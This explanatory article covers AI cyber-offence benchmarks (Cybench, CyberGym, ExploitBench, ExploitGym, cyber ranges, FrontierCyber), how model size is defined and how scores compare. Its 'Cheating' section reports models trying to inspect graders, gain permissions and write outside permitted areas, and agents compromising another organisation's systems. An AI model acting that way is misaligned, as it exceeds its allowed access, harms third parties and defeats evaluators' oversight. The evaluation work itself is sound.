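# Cyber-Offence Benchmark Scores and Model Size: What They Measure and What They Show

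## What is being measured, and what "smaller model" means

A cyber-offence benchmark is a fixed set of hacking tasks that evaluators give to an AI model under controlled conditions to count how many it completes. The models are mostly large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The tasks range from short puzzles to multi-step attacks on a simulated company network. Developers, governments and researchers use the scores to rank models, track how quickly hacking ability is growing and judge how dangerous a model might be. People also cite the scores in a dispute about model size. Far more people can run a small model than a large one, so it matters whether only the largest models have serious hacking ability.

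### Vulnerabilities, exploits and agents

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how a system is configured, that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working attack on that flaw. Finding a vulnerability and building an exploit are different skills. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI of the public evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos models, calls them vulnerability discovery and exploit development. Discovery might mean reading through a large codebase for a line that could corrupt the computer's memory. Exploit development starts from a known flaw and ends with the program crashing or running the attacker's code. A complete attack needs both. Most of the fifteen or so benchmarks that Epoch AI gathered measure exploit development, so a model's "cyber score" usually gives more information about that skill than about discovery.

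A language model by itself only reads and writes text. To attempt a hacking task, it has to repeatedly run commands on a computer, read the output and choose the next step. An AI agent is a model working in such a loop. The software that runs the loop is called the harness, or scaffold in some sources. It passes the model's commands to the computer, returns the output, supplies tools and keeps a memory of earlier steps. A benchmark therefore always tests a model together with a harness, which may come from the model's developer, the evaluator or somebody else.

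Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Evaluators cap the number of tokens a model may use in one attempt. This cap, called the token budget, is a rough measure of the computing effort spent during the test. Budgets vary widely with the task. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on short tasks and 100 million per run on a simulated network.

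Safeguards are measures that limit what users can get out of a model. The developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, use a classifier (a separate program that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable) to block exchanges, or monitor accounts and close those that misuse the service. Evaluators often switch safeguards off to find out the most a model can do. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did so for the closed US models in their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), but the versions on public sale keep them on. Scores obtained this way describe the model's ability, and members of the public who buy access may not be able to use all of it.

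### Who runs the tests, and what the scores are for

Developers test their own models before release and publish some of the results. OpenAI, for instance, uses fifteen simulated networks, and Anthropic and Microsoft have built their own tests. Governments also test models. AISI has tracked the cyber capabilities of leading models since 2023, and CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Universities contribute public benchmarks, such as Carnegie Mellon's ExploitBench, which AISI and CAISI used in their joint test. Private companies also evaluate models. The security company Irregular has a benchmark on which Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have reported results, and XBOW and Lyptus Research have run tests. No single body collects all these results in a common format. When Epoch AI tried to combine the published scores into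 one index, it had to read several off other organisations' charts.

The simplest use of the scores is to rank models and plot their progress, as in that index. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025.

Scores have more direct consequences inside the companies. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an industry body, describes how its member firms set thresholds: levels of capability at which a firm must investigate further, add safeguards or restrict a model's release. Most of the cyber thresholds are versions of two criteria: that the model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or that it can carry out an attack from beginning to end without a human. The wording varies by firm. Microsoft has four levels, from "low" to "critical", whereas Amazon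 asks whether a model would give a moderately skilled person material help in finding and exploiting new, high-value flaws. Whether a model meets a threshold depends heavily on how a firm interprets words such as "significant" and "material", for which the firms have no shared definitions. The Forum advises firms to consider several evaluations together because one result is unlikely to be conclusive.

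Governments also use the scores to gauge how much time defenders have to prepare. AISI treats the gap between the leading models and their followers as a period in which defenders can use the best systems to find and fix weaknesses, before comparable ability becomes available without safeguards. The length of that period depends on which models are following, and people often mean these followers when they speak of "smaller" models.

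### Parameters, total and active

Strictly, a model's size is its number of parameters. These are numerical values, set during training, that determine how the model turns input text into output text. Current models have billions of parameters, and some have trillions.

In the simplest design, called dense, every parameter helps process every token. Many recent models instead use a design called mixture of experts. Parts of the network consist of many parallel blocks, the "experts", and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. Such a model has two sizes. Its total parameter count includes all the values it has learned, while its active parameter count includes only those it uses for a given token.

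The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters in total and about 5.1 billion active. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the practical difference between the two counts with an older model, Mixtral 8x7B. The computation for each token depends on the active count, so Mixtral needs about as much as a dense model of 13 billion parameters. The memory it occupies depends on the total, because all 47 billion parameters have to be loaded in case the router selects them.

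The table adds gpt-oss-20b and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The latter's model card, *Kimi K3*, also gives both numbers. The last column is calculated by division.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 17% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | 4% |
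| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 4% |

gpt-oss-120b has more than five times as many total parameters as gpt-oss-20b, but only about 1.4 times as many active parameters (those used for each token). Mixtral has fewer than half as many total parameters as gpt-oss-120b but more than twice as many active ones, so a claim that either is the smaller model needs to specify which count it uses.

The memory a model needs also depends on how many bits each parameter takes up. OpenAI compressed most of the parameters of its two models to about four bits each, so the larger fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor and the smaller can run in as little as 16 gigabytes.

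### Three meanings of "smaller"

Discussions of AI and hacking use "smaller model" in at least three senses, often without marking the change from one to another.

The first is the strict one, fewer parameters, with the ambiguity between total and active just described.

The second meaning refers to a model's place in its developer's price list. Companies sell their models in ranges, with a flagship at the top and faster, cheaper versions below it. Epoch AI's table describes GPT-5 nano as the smallest version of what was then OpenAI's flagship, and GPT-5.4 mini is a later example of a cheaper version. The cheaper versions presumably have fewer parameters than the flagship. But a name such as "mini" only places a model within its own range, so one company's mini could be larger than another's main product.

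The third sense concerns access and rank. An open-weight model is one whose parameters ("weights") anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers can use it only through the developer's service. In AISI's testing, the most capable models at hacking have always been closed, with the open ones some distance behind. Epoch AI calculates that the best open-weight models have also trailed the best closed ones in general capability, by an average of four months since January 2026. People can easily take "behind" to mean "smaller", particularly because many open-weight models are small enough to run on one machine.

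Kimi K3 is a "smaller model" only in the third sense, as an open-weight model that trails the leaders. In the first sense, parameter count, it is very large. Kimi (2026), the name under which Moonshot AI publishes its models, announced it as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. For each token it uses almost as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b has in total, and the company recommends running it on 64 or more specialised processors. The company also acknowledges that K3's overall performance trails that of two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In their joint government test, UK AISI and CAISI found K3 significantly below the leading closed models at hacking too. On a simulated corporate network, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, against 28.5 steps for the best US models.

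It may also have fewer parameters than the models ahead of it, but this is unknown because their developers do not publish the figure. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, reports that parameter counts are no longer available for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Outsiders have tried to estimate the sizes of closed models. One paper, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, assumes that larger models can store more facts. It tested models of known size on factual questions of varying difficulty, fitted a curve relating their scores to their parameter counts, and extended that curve to closed models. It estimated 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6. The post *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* shows that these estimates depend heavily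 on the method. Changing the penalty for wrong answers and fitting the curve only to mixture-of-experts models reduced the GPT-5.5 estimate to 2.6 trillion. The post's alternative estimates for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from 9.1 trillion to about 163 trillion. The paper's author has since accepted that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". GPT-5.5 would be slightly smaller than Kimi K3 at 2.6 trillion parameters, and more than three times as large at 9.7 trillion.

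The missing parameter counts cannot be inferred from price, because price reflects the seller's margin and commercial strategy as well as the computing work per token. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised rates, a 100-million-token run would cost about $85 on either of two closed Claude models, an estimated $46 on the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

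### From a score to a threat

In the same joint test, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Four premises are needed to argue from such scores that the first model is more dangerous and, more generally, that larger models score higher, so smaller ones pose less of a threat, and the difference in scores shows roughly how much less.

1. A score reflects what the model can do. If a model completes a third of the tasks, this is because it has the skill for that third and lacks it for the others. The harness, the token budget, the safeguards and any answers the model met in training have not decided the result.

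2. The scores of two models lie on the same scale. A higher number means more ability and an equal number means equal ability, including where different organisations ran the tests, at different times and with different equipment.

3. Capability rises with parameter count. Only this premise connects the scores to size in the strict sense, and anyone who relies on it has to choose between total and active parameters. It has a close relative in company practice. The Frontier Model Forum describes thresholds based on training compute, the amount of calculation that went into making a model, as a stand-in for capability. Training compute depends on the quantity of training text as well as on the number of parameters, so the two measures can disagree.

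4. Doing well on the test means being able to do harm outside it. The model would have to succeed against systems that real organisations use and defend, on behalf of someone who has access to it and wants to cause damage.

Not every use of the scores depends on all four premises. A government that wants to know how soon open-weight models will match today's closed ones doesn't need parameter counts, but it does need comparable scores, and those scores must bear on real attacks for the answer to help defenders. A rule that exempted every model below a certain number of parameters would depend heavily on the third premise. A developer who compares two versions of its own model in the same harness, with the same budget, relies much less on the second premise.

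## What each kind of test counts, and where its scale ends

A model can score 30% on one cyber benchmark by completing hundreds of attacks and get the same score on another without completing any. To interpret a score, a reader has to know what the evaluators gave the model, what they counted as success and how they checked it. The main benchmarks range from short puzzles and known flaws in single programs to attacks on whole networks and on real phones and databases.

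### Capture-the-flag puzzles

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the model must find a hidden string, the flag, by exploiting a deliberate weakness in a program, website or encrypted file. Universities and companies have long used these puzzles for training, and contests regularly produce new ones. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) collects 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions. For each task, the model receives a short description, some files and a Linux machine with security tools. There is often a second machine to attack. A program compares the model's answer with the flag and gives 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise.

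Zhang and colleagues also split each task into smaller questions, such as which file contains the flaw, so that a model can earn partial credit. The score on the public leaderboard is the share of tasks a model solved without guidance, and it excludes partial credit. The researchers measured a task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it in the original contest. These times ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Without guidance, none of the eight models they tested in 2024 solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. Every task comes with a script that solves it, so a perfect score is possible.

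AISI has its own set of CTF tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* counts 95 of them, while other accounts give 96. The hardest include breaking encryption and unpacking disguised malicious software. AISI sorts the tasks into four tiers (technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert), and Epoch AI treats each tier as a separate benchmark. Scoring 50% on the expert tier takes far more skill than scoring 50% on the apprentice tier, although both are scores on "AISI's CTF tasks".

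### Reproducing a known flaw

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a model can trigger a known flaw. It contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. All are mistakes in how a program handles memory, and all came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for flaws by feeding programs large numbers of random inputs. In the standard setting, the model receives the source code from before the fix and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. It must then write an input, such as a malformed image file, that makes the program crash.

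The evaluators run this input on the versions of the program from before and after the repair. Both versions contain extra checks that stop the program when it misuses memory. The model succeeds if the old version crashes and the repaired one does not. It doesn't need to gain any control over the program, and the description leaves it much less to search for. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.4% of the flaws with the description and 3.5% without it.

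A crash that occurs only in the old version doesn't identify the flaw that caused it. Developers may have repaired several flaws between the two versions, and an input that triggers any of them will pass. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) examined a run in which GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, passed 1,286 tasks, or 85.3%. They compared the crash reports automatically and used another AI model to trace the cause when the comparison was inconclusive. In 89 of the passes, the input appeared to trigger a different flaw from the intended one, and in another 10 the evidence was insufficient. Without these 99 passes, the score falls to 78.8%.

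There were also errors in the other direction. Twenty inputs appeared to trigger the intended flaw but received no credit because the repaired version also crashed. Nobody has independently checked Ding and Wu's verdicts on individual inputs, so 78.8% is an estimate.

### Turning a flaw into an attack

A crash is an early stage of most attacks on a program's memory. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how much further a model can get, using 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome and related browsers that runs the JavaScript in web pages. The model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the repair, which reveals where the flaw is. It then has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one action.

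The score covers 16 steps in five groups:

- running the flawed code (two steps);
- triggering the flaw (three steps);
- gaining limited control over memory inside the sandbox, a barrier designed to contain the damage (four steps);
- extending that control beyond the sandbox (five steps);
- taking over the program and making it run code of the attacker's choosing (two steps).

Software checks every step without a human or AI judge, and V8's normal defences stay switched on.

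*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers many more flaws in less detail. Of its 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The model starts roughly where CyberGym ends, with an input that already triggers the flaw. It also receives the source code and a description of the flaw, but not the repair. It has two hours to run code that it has no permission to run and use that code to read a secret flag. An AI judge then checks the record of the attempt to confirm that the model used the intended flaw. The model gets no credit for partial progress.

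In ExploitGym's main experiments, which had standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). When Wang and colleagues repeated the solved tasks with the defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. Most of the complete exploits this benchmark counts are therefore attacks on a target with weakened protection.

### Attacks across a network

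In a cyber range, evaluators place the model on a simulated network and give it an objective, and the model has to find the whole route by itself. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and divides the attack into 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 14 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial control system and has seven steps.

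The usual score is the average number of steps completed, and it has risen quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that, with a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) averaged 1.7 steps of the company attack and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) averaged 9.8. But some steps take much longer than others. The best single run, which had a larger budget, completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps represented only about 6 of the 14 hours of expert work (43%).

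Evaluators also count how often a model completes the entire attack. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Completion counts and average steps cannot be converted into each other. For Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, AISI published only the number of completed runs, again 3 of 10, so Epoch AI could not include that result in an index built on average steps.

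Irregular's CyScenarioBench has ten long attack scenarios and counts only runs that a model completes from beginning to end. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and its successor Mythos 5 36.7%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the latest results, 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once, so most of its failures were in scenarios it could sometimes finish.

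### Real systems without planted flaws

All the exploit and reproduction tests above start from a flaw that the evaluators already know. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark in which the evaluators usually don't know of one. Its targets are real products, including phones, routers, databases and widely used software libraries, with most of their normal defences in place. The evaluators set an objective, such as reading the messages on a phone, and fix the model's starting position, tools and budget, but they don't say which flaw to use. A hidden flag, which the model can obtain only by reaching the objective, confirms success. Some challenges use an older version of a product with a known flaw, and Irregular marks these separately because they don't require the model to discover anything.

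Because these challenges have no known solution, nobody can say in advance how hard they are. Irregular sorts them into four bands of estimated difficulty, based on features such as the software's complexity, the strength of its defences and how closely researchers have already examined it. After the run, its experts also look for partial progress, such as a real flaw that the model found but could not use to reach the objective.

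Irregular ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same 226 challenges:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 15% (34 solved) | 38% (86 solved) |

GPT-6 Astra solved more than twice as many challenges and found several flaws that the products' developers did not know about. The difficulty bands are not fully reliable. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. Irregular warns that a single difficulty estimate can be wrong and recommends reading the results across the whole suite.

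The targets also change. A challenge can become harder within months if companies repair flaws in the target, or easier if someone publishes them. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the suite and at the same time. A model that scores 38% next year will not necessarily have matched GPT-6 Astra.

### One percentage, seven meanings

The table shows what a score of about 31% would mean on each benchmark. For ExploitBench, the score is the average share of the 16 steps that a model reached, which is how Epoch AI scores the test. Lee and Brumley's paper instead mainly counts the flaws on which a model reached each group of steps.

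| Benchmark | What a score of about 31% would mean |
|---|---|
| Cybench | About 12 of 40 puzzles solved |
| CyberGym | About 470 of 1,507 known flaws triggered, each shown by a crash |
| ExploitBench | Possibly all 41 flaws triggered (5 of 16 steps each), with no control over the program |
| ExploitGym | About 280 of 898 flaws turned into complete exploits, with standard defences off |
| The Last Ones | 10 of 32 steps on average, possibly with no run completed |
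| CyScenarioBench | About 3 in 10 runs completed from beginning to end |
| FrontierCyber | About 70 of 226 objectives reached on real systems |

The ExploitBench row helps interpret the 32% that Kimi K3 scored in the joint UK and US government test. If the evaluators calculated that score by averaging the steps, a model could score nearly as high without producing a working exploit. On ExploitGym, 32% would have meant about 1.8 times as many successes as the best model achieved in the original two-hour experiments.

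### Ceilings

A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the attainable maximum that they no longer distinguish between models. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best Cybench scores rose from about 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Epoch AI considers that Mythos Preview has since essentially saturated the test.

In the main experiment of Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench paper, dated 15 May 2026, none of the eight publicly available models could use any of the 41 flaws to run its own code. Less than four months later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, which leaves the benchmark unable to measure any further improvement.

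People in the industry had already noticed the problem. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that its AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), he nevertheless said the field was "very far away" from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment.

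Near the ceiling, a large difference in ability can appear as a small difference in score. For example, in the network attack category of Irregular's older "Atomic" suite, a set of short, well-defined tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and its GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. On FrontierCyber, which has a much higher ceiling, Sol solved 34 challenges and Astra solved 86.

The same effect contributed to a dispute about Mythos Preview. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of tests and slightly better on AISI's expert CTF tasks. According to Epoch AI, this was because some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and many of the tests were nearly saturated. Mythos Preview had a clear lead on the newer exploit benchmarks.

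The ceiling can also lie below 100%. Some tasks may be impossible, or their instructions may be too vague for any model to know what the evaluators want. Epoch AI corrects for this by dividing a model's score by its estimate of the attainable maximum:

adjusted score = reported score ÷ attainable maximum

The maximum achievable score on ExploitGym is estimated at 65%. Many software flaws can crash a program but never allow an attacker to run code, and the benchmark's creators did not have a working exploit for every case. They told Epoch AI they thought 60–70% of the flaws could be exploited with the defences off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports ExploitGym scores of 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the maximum is 65%, GPT-6 Astra has solved about 65% of the exploitable cases and GPT-5.6 Sol about 47%. The uncertainty in the maximum alone puts GPT-6 Astra's share between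 61% and 71%.

Epoch AI treats 95% as the maximum score on CyberGym because it found that about 5% of the descriptions were not specific enough. It suspects that the true limit is lower and that the test is already saturated. Ding and Wu's audit supports the suspicion that many tasks have problems. It found that the description, the repair or the program versions didn't properly match the intended flaw in 338 tasks, or 22.4%. In 110 of them, the description and the listed repair both concerned a different flaw.

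A model can still score above 77.6%, because it can pass faulty tasks, and GLM-5.3 passed 234 of the 338. The faults make some tasks harder to pass and let models pass others for the wrong reason, so a difference of a few points between two high CyberGym scores may have little to do with skill.

An AI agent working alone through a command line could not have scored 100% at Insomni'hack, a live hacking competition, however skilled it was. The top team used AI to solve 27 of the 30 challenges, according to Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*. One of the other three involved a file of about eight gigabytes, which was too large for the AI tools. Another required a person to play a video game on a physical console, and the last required someone to manipulate the organisers face to face.

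### Floors

If a test is too hard, weak models all score close to zero, so their scores can't show which is better. Because ExploitBench records intermediate steps, its results show the effect of both a ceiling and a floor on the same models. For each group of steps, the table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached at least one step, combining three attempts. The last row counts only the final step.

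| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 40 |
| Triggers the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 16 | 5 |
| Limited control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Control beyond the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The five models would tie on a benchmark that counted only the first stage. If it counted only the last stage, Mythos Preview would be far ahead and the other four would tie at zero, even though Kimi K2.6 triggered 16 flaws, Haiku 4.5 triggered 5, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly got further than either.

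ExploitGym has no such intermediate scores. In its original experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 flaws, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 12, Claude Opus 4.7 on 7 and GLM-5.1 on 4, each less than 2% of the total. Differences this small can have causes other than skill. Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but scored lower, and in its recorded attempts it often gave up early after deciding that a flaw could not be exploited. A benchmark can therefore be almost useless for comparing small models even if it is excellent for comparing the strongest ones.

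The zeros in FrontierCyber's Elite band also don't show how close either model came, or whether any of these challenges has a solution. Irregular concluded that the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Yet in OpenAI's own expert-led assessments, GPT-6 Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath. The two tests had different targets and were run differently, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But OpenAI's result is a good reason not to treat 0% on Elite as proof that the model can't carry out such attacks.

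### Contamination

Language models learn from text, much of it from the internet. If that text includes the solutions to a benchmark, a model may recall an answer instead of working it out, a problem researchers call contamination. Hacking benchmarks are particularly exposed to it because security researchers publish detailed accounts of old flaws and CTF players publish their solutions. In Irregular's chart of Cybench scores, some results for older models are adjusted downwards for this reason.

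One way to check for contamination is to compare a model's results on flaws that became public before and after its training data ends. Wang and colleagues did this for four models in the CyberGym paper and found no statistically significant difference, but the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the newer ones, and the second figure represents only 8 of 142 flaws. The models also date from 2025, when scores were low, so the result is weak evidence about the models that now score above 80%.

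Another approach is to write new tasks and keep them private. On Irregular's private hard tasks, the leading models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn that year. These tasks had no published solutions to memorise, so memorisation cannot explain all of the rise in Cybench scores over the same period. Irregular attributes the increase to several factors, including better reasoning, better-chosen training data, and improved harnesses and tools.

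OpenAI took a third route after its perfect score on ExploitBench, which used flaws that had been public for some time. Because of OpenAI's concerns about contamination, it built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. The scores were much lower:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 5.5% | 39.0% |

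One would expect this if both models had benefited from old solutions, but there are other possible explanations. For the original test, Lee and Brumley chose flaws that were known, or strongly suspected, to let an attacker run code. Some of the 20 new flaws may be harder to exploit or may not allow code execution. OpenAI also describes the new results as rates of successful code execution, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.5% on the original test may include credit for intermediate steps. Whatever the explanation, the two models' scores differ sevenfold on the new version, though they were fairly close on the old one.

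Models can quickly reach the top score on recent tasks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Attackers had exploited all 12 after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview, with eight attempts at each, exploited every one. The study also measured the amount of simulated money stolen, which still separated Mythos Preview ($35 million) from the next-best model (about $20 million).

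ExploitBench has a partial defence against memorised answers. For the steps that demonstrate control over memory, the grading software creates fresh random values, rearranges the memory and repeats the check three times. The model gets credit only if its exploit works every time, so an exploit fails if it contains a fixed memory address copied from a published account or noted down from an earlier attempt. Lee and Brumley found such addresses in 429 submissions, none of which earned credit for them. A model can still remember the general approach to a type of flaw, as a human specialist would, and Lee and Brumley don't claim to have ruled out memorisation.

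### Cheating

A model can also score by interfering with the test. ExploitBench prevents this mainly by keeping the grading separate from the work. The model may change its own copy of the program freely, but the grader runs each submission on an untouched copy and reports only which steps succeeded. The model cannot access the grader's files. After each run, another program searches the record for suspicious actions. In the main experiment, it flagged 19 cases in which models tried to inspect the grader or gain extra permissions, and two in which they tried to write files outside their permitted area. All of these attempts failed.

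On ExploitGym, models often reached the flag through a different flaw from the one they had been given. GPT-5.5 did this for 90 of its 210 flags and Mythos Preview for 69 of its 226. The ExploitGym team, Wang and colleagues, regard this as evidence of real ability, since the model had found or recalled another flaw, but they exclude these flags from the main score to compare models on the same tasks. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 8% if all flags are counted and by 31% if only exploits of the intended flaw are. The main score depends on AI judges to decide whether an exploit used the intended flaw. When humans checked 58 attempts, one judge agreed with them on all 58 and the other on 56.

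Some models have attacked systems outside the test. OpenAI disclosed that agents running ExploitGym had compromised another organisation's systems in what it calls the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models and data. It then built a simulated version of the test, with tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure, and gave models the test's hardest tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Taking a flag from the surrounding infrastructure may show considerable hacking skill, but it doesn't show that the model could exploit the flaw in the task.

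## Putting different models on one scale

Two models' scores on the same benchmark may not be fairly comparable, for example if one evaluator allowed a single attempt at each task and another allowed sixteen. Scores on different benchmarks don't share a unit. Some evaluators address this by converting scores into lengths of human working time. Others use statistics to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty.

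### One attempt or sixteen

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that fails a task may solve it on the next try. Evaluators therefore often report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, p, the chance of at least one success is one minus the chance that all k attempts fail:

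pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a model with a 20% chance per attempt, this gives:

| Attempts (k) | 1 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one success | 20% | 67% | 83% | 93% | 97% |

Published cyber scores use several values of k. Most benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection count single attempts. Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, a set of 405 smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025, uses k = 8. OpenAI uses k = 12 for its CTF tasks and k = 16 for its simulated networks. OpenAI's CTF score and a single-attempt score on Cybench are therefore different quantities, although both are percentages of CTF tasks solved.

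The formula can convert a pass@12 score back into a single-attempt score only if all the tasks are equally hard for the model. Suppose a model scores 93% at k = 12. If it has the same chance of solving every task, its single-attempt score is 20%. If it solves 93% of the tasks every time and the rest never, its single-attempt score is 93%. Any score between the two is also possible.

Evidence from software tasks points towards the second case. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents. When a model attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Extra attempts therefore add less than the formula predicts. They can still add a good deal in cyber tests. Most of GPT-6 Astra's failed runs on CyScenarioBench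 were in scenarios that it completed on another attempt.

A score based on several attempts can be an average rather than a pass@k score. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and reported the average success rate. A model with a 20% chance of success per attempt would score about 20% by that method and about 67% under pass@5. The extra attempts only make the average less noisy. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of the cost of security agents, also reports an average, over three runs per Cybench task, but the model may submit up to three answers in each run.

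Which figure is more useful depends on the attacker. Someone who can retry unnoticed, and can tell when an attack has worked, benefits from every extra attempt. The single-attempt rate is the relevant figure for someone whose first failure would set off an alarm.

### Time horizons

A percentage of tasks solved means little without knowing how hard the tasks were. The time horizon expresses the result as a length of human work instead. METR introduced the measure in 2025 for software tasks, and AISI and Lyptus Research have since applied it to hacking. The calculation has four steps:

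1. The evaluators time human experts on each task, or estimate how long an expert would need.
2. They run the model on every task, preferably more than once.
3. They fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of task length is an equal step.
4. They read off the task length at which the curve passes through a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

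The curve has the formula

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = s × log₂(H ÷ t)

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes, H is the 50% horizon and s is the slope. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, and s is the amount by which it falls each time the task length doubles. For a task of length H, both sides are zero and the chance of success is 50%.

Take an invented model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.7. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.7 gives 1.98, so the task has to be 1.98 halvings shorter than 60 minutes. That makes the 80% horizon about 15 minutes. The whole curve looks like this:

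| Human time for the task | 7.5 min | 15 min | 30 min | 60 min | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 89% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

If the slope were 0.35 instead, the 50% horizon would still be 60 minutes, but the 80% horizon would drop to just under 4 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in reliability.

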